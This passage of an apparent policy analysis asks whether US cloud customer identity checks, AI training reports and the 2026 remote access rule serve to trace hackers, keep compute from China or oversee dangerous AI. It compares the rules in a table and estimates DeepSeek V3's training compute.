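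To keep compute from China, officials would look for Chinese companies and their subsidiaries, wherever they were. A company's headquarters and parent would matter more than its individual owners. The threshold would have to exclude ordinary business customers but still cover a cluster that could train a useful model. The supplier would need to act before the customer received the compute, because a report filed after training would come too late to prevent it.

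Overseeing dangerous AI would require information about all the most advanced developers, including American ones. The threshold for including a developer could be very high at first. Officials would want to know what a model could do, how it performed in safety tests and whether anyone could steal it. They would also need staff who understood the answers and some power to demand changes.

An overseer could treat allies differently without losing much information. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American cloud company might report a customer in an allied country to that country's own government, perhaps on condition that the two governments share some information. A report on the British lab, for example, would go to the British government. This could reduce conflicts over privacy and encourage other countries to adopt similar rules.

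The table sets out these requirements and then the four sets of rules that Commerce has proposed or issued.

| | Who is covered | Size threshold | Information | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to trace hackers | Customers from every country, ideally including Americans | None | Names, payments, internet addresses | Providers keep it for investigators |
| Needed to keep compute from China | Chinese companies and their subsidiaries | Low, but above ordinary business use | Headquarters, parent companies, amount of compute | Suppliers refuse the customer or seek permission |
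| Needed to oversee dangerous AI | All leading developers | High | Abilities, safety tests, security of weights | Specialists review it and can demand changes |
| 2024 identity checks | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners | None | Names, payments, internet addresses | Providers keep it for investigators |
| 2024 AI training reports | Foreign persons | High, with 10^26 operations in the interim test | Identity, size of the run, security of weights | Commerce can ask questions |
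| 2024 proposal for developers' reports | US persons | High, with the same figure for models | Training plans, safety tests, security of weights | Commerce can ask questions |
| 2026 remote access rule | Companies headquartered in China and other listed countries | Low, about 760 H100 chips | Headquarters, ownership, amount of compute | Suppliers need a license |

### Identity checks and hackers

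The identity checks are almost exactly what an investigator of foreign hackers would ask for. The Bureau of Industry and Security set no minimum amount of compute for the checks and refused to exempt small providers. If it had been worried mainly about China's AI industry, it could safely have exempted small web hosts that owned no AI chips.

The bureau's power to restrict accounts also suggests that the rules are meant to help find hackers. Before restricting a whole country, the secretary of commerce would have to consider whether it had a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, under which the two governments help each other collect evidence, and how easily American investigators had obtained information about servers used from there. Both factors matter for finding a hacker but have little to do with how advanced the country's AI developers are.

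The exemption for Americans is the main mismatch between the rules and the goal of stopping hackers, because it gives hackers a reason to pose as Americans. The wording of the 2021 order explains the exemption better than any hidden interest in AI, since Trump told Commerce to check foreign customers before anyone in the White House had connected the cloud rules to AI training.

Some critics doubted that the checks would work. ITIF argued that customers' details might not help investigators, because the information they can act on depends on the attack. But even if the checks proved useless against hackers, that would not show that Commerce secretly wanted them for something else, since officials can sincerely pursue an aim by poor means.

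### AI reports and the size of a model

The purpose of the AI training reports is harder to classify. They covered only foreigners, which suggests that rivalry was the motive, but the threshold in Biden's interim test was far too high to deny China useful computing power.

DeepSeek's V3 model shows how much the test would have missed. The company used about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 10 billion chip-seconds. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the total was:

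10^10 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^24 operations

Training V3 took about one twenty-fifth of 10^26 operations, so if DeepSeek had trained it on rented chips in Virginia, the provider would not have had to report it under that test. Under the 2026 rule, a data center in Malaysia importing 2,048 similar chips for DeepSeek would need a supplier with a license. Commerce could have chosen a lower figure for the cloud reports, but the one Biden gave it was better suited to watching for unusually powerful models than to holding back a rival.

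The questions about model weights also fit oversight better than denial. If a British lab trained a powerful model and stored it carelessly, hackers or spies could steal it, so the American government would have good reason to ask about its security. If a Chinese military lab trained the model, the dangerous user would already have it, and stronger protection would mostly keep other people out. A government interested only in denying China compute would therefore not need to ask how the weights are protected.

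Counter-espionage is another possible reason for these questions. The bureau wanted to know about "insider threat events" from the previous four years, meaning breaches caused by employees or others with access. An intelligence agency could use the answers to learn how foreign spies steal AI models, even if it had no interest in how safely the lab trained them.

One passage in the draft does suggest that denial was a purpose of the rules. After assessing a provider's compliance, the Bureau of Industry and Security could recommend measures to address the risk that customers would use American servers "to train a foreign-owned large AI model" of the kind the rule described. The bureau thus treated the training itself as a risk to reduce, whoever the foreign owner was. It could only recommend these measures, but it could count a provider's failure to adopt them as a reason for closer scrutiny.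 A cautious company might have turned away foreign AI customers to avoid that scrutiny.

The bureau could also review a provider's transactions under its older information technology rules, which let the secretary prohibit some transactions. Those rules mainly concern foreign technology coming into the United States, so it is unclear whether they would have applied to a foreign lab renting American chips.

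The bureau also didn't plan for much review. It expected 500 notifications under the whole proposal and assumed that two officials would each spend ten hours on every one, for a total of 10,000 hours, or about five people working full-time for a year. (The bureau put the cost at $409,200, but its own figures multiply to $1,023,000.) Five people could read the reports and ask follow-up questions, but they could hardly test foreign models for dangerous abilities or supervise the developers. Other officials might have helped.

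Under the two proposals together, Commerce would have learned about very large training runs by both Americans and foreigners, except runs by foreigners who did not use American cloud companies and runs that fell outside the interim cluster test. The AI reports leave out Americans, and the developers' reports fill most of that gap. Without the developers' reports, the omission would seem arbitrary, and the AI reports, with their high threshold, would look like an odd kind of safety rule.

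### Where the argument holds

The argument from foreign focus is strongest against the 2026 rule. The bureau chose customers by headquarters location, set a threshold well below the size of a leading training run, and required a license instead of a safety report. Under section 744.24, a careful Chinese lab faces the same control as a reckless one, while a reckless British lab faces none.

Even there, the goal of denying access to computing power does not explain everything. The rule apparently leaves a gap for chips that have never left the United States. The limits of current export law explain this gap better than a lack of interest in closing it, since Congress could close it with the Remote Access Security Act. The possible sales of H200 chips are harder to explain by legal limits, because officials chose to allow them.

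The argument fails for the 2024 identity checks, because their foreign focus came from a policy about hackers. The AI training reports are a mixed case. Raimondo plainly wanted to limit China's access, but most of what the bureau wrote would have helped it watch foreign developers more than stop them. The reports from American developers also make it hard to say that the administration had no interest in safety.

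### One rule with several purposes

The same customer checks can serve both purposes. Egan and Heim designed theirs to close gaps in export controls and to prepare for domestic safety rules. They argued that when the government looks for ways to keep technology from hostile armies, it should seek measures that also protect the public from dangerous AI.

Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because they feared it would push China to concentrate on its own technology or find compute elsewhere. A House bill of July 2023 would have moved towards such a ban by prohibiting support for remote use of controlled chips. An American company that sells a chip cannot take it back or control its use, but one that rents it out can see how much compute the customer uses and cut off access at any time.

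Monitoring Chinese labs conflicts with denying them computing power. When a lab trains its models on American machines, the US government can learn something about the size and timing of its work. Driving the lab away may slow it down, but the government will then know less about what it is doing. The 2024 proposal favoured monitoring, since it would have required large training runs to be reported without blocking them. Denial takes priority under the 2026 rule, although license applications will still give officials some information.

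Different people could therefore support the 2024 proposal for different reasons. An FBI agent might want the internet addresses, a China specialist might want the names of large customers, and a safety researcher might want the size of each training run. Different White House officials drafted the 2021 and 2023 orders, and Commerce had to combine the two, so the proposal probably doesn't reflect a single intention.

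While the Commerce Department worked on the proposal, it was also looking for ways to regulate the cloud through export controls, according to the South China Morning Post. Raimondo may have expected to use the reports to learn whether Chinese companies were training large models on American machines, and export controls to stop them if they were. That would fit her remark that the next step depended on what the department found.

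### Effects that drafters may not have intended

A government can also use a rule for a purpose its drafters did not intend. Fortune (2024) reported that Washington could use the proposed requirements to "choke off" an important source of compute for Chinese companies. The proposal would not have let Commerce cut off a customer merely for being Chinese, but a Chinese developer might still have left to avoid appearing in a report. NetChoice's Szabo worried that the reports might discourage international collaboration, which would affect British and Japanese researchers as well.

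Supporters have since found new reasons for customer checks. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for them almost entirely as a way to keep compute from China. It notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed such checks. The Trump administration, however, proposed them to catch hackers.

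The fellow's main example is Shenzhen University's use of restricted chips through Amazon, which Reuters uncovered. The 2024 proposal might not have alerted the government to this any sooner. The university spent far too little to have paid for a reportable training run. If its Chinese intermediary was a reseller, that company would have had to verify the university and keep a file, but Commerce would not have seen the file unless someone had a reason to ask.

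The fellow wants providers to verify customers and report their identities to the federal government. In response to fears of surveillance, the fellow says officials would not see the private content of anyone's work. Such a system could have revealed the university if it covered customers who rented through intermediaries. It would also have to cover fairly small accounts and send the government far more names than the 2024 proposal would have, including those of many foreign customers who were neither hacking nor training a large model.
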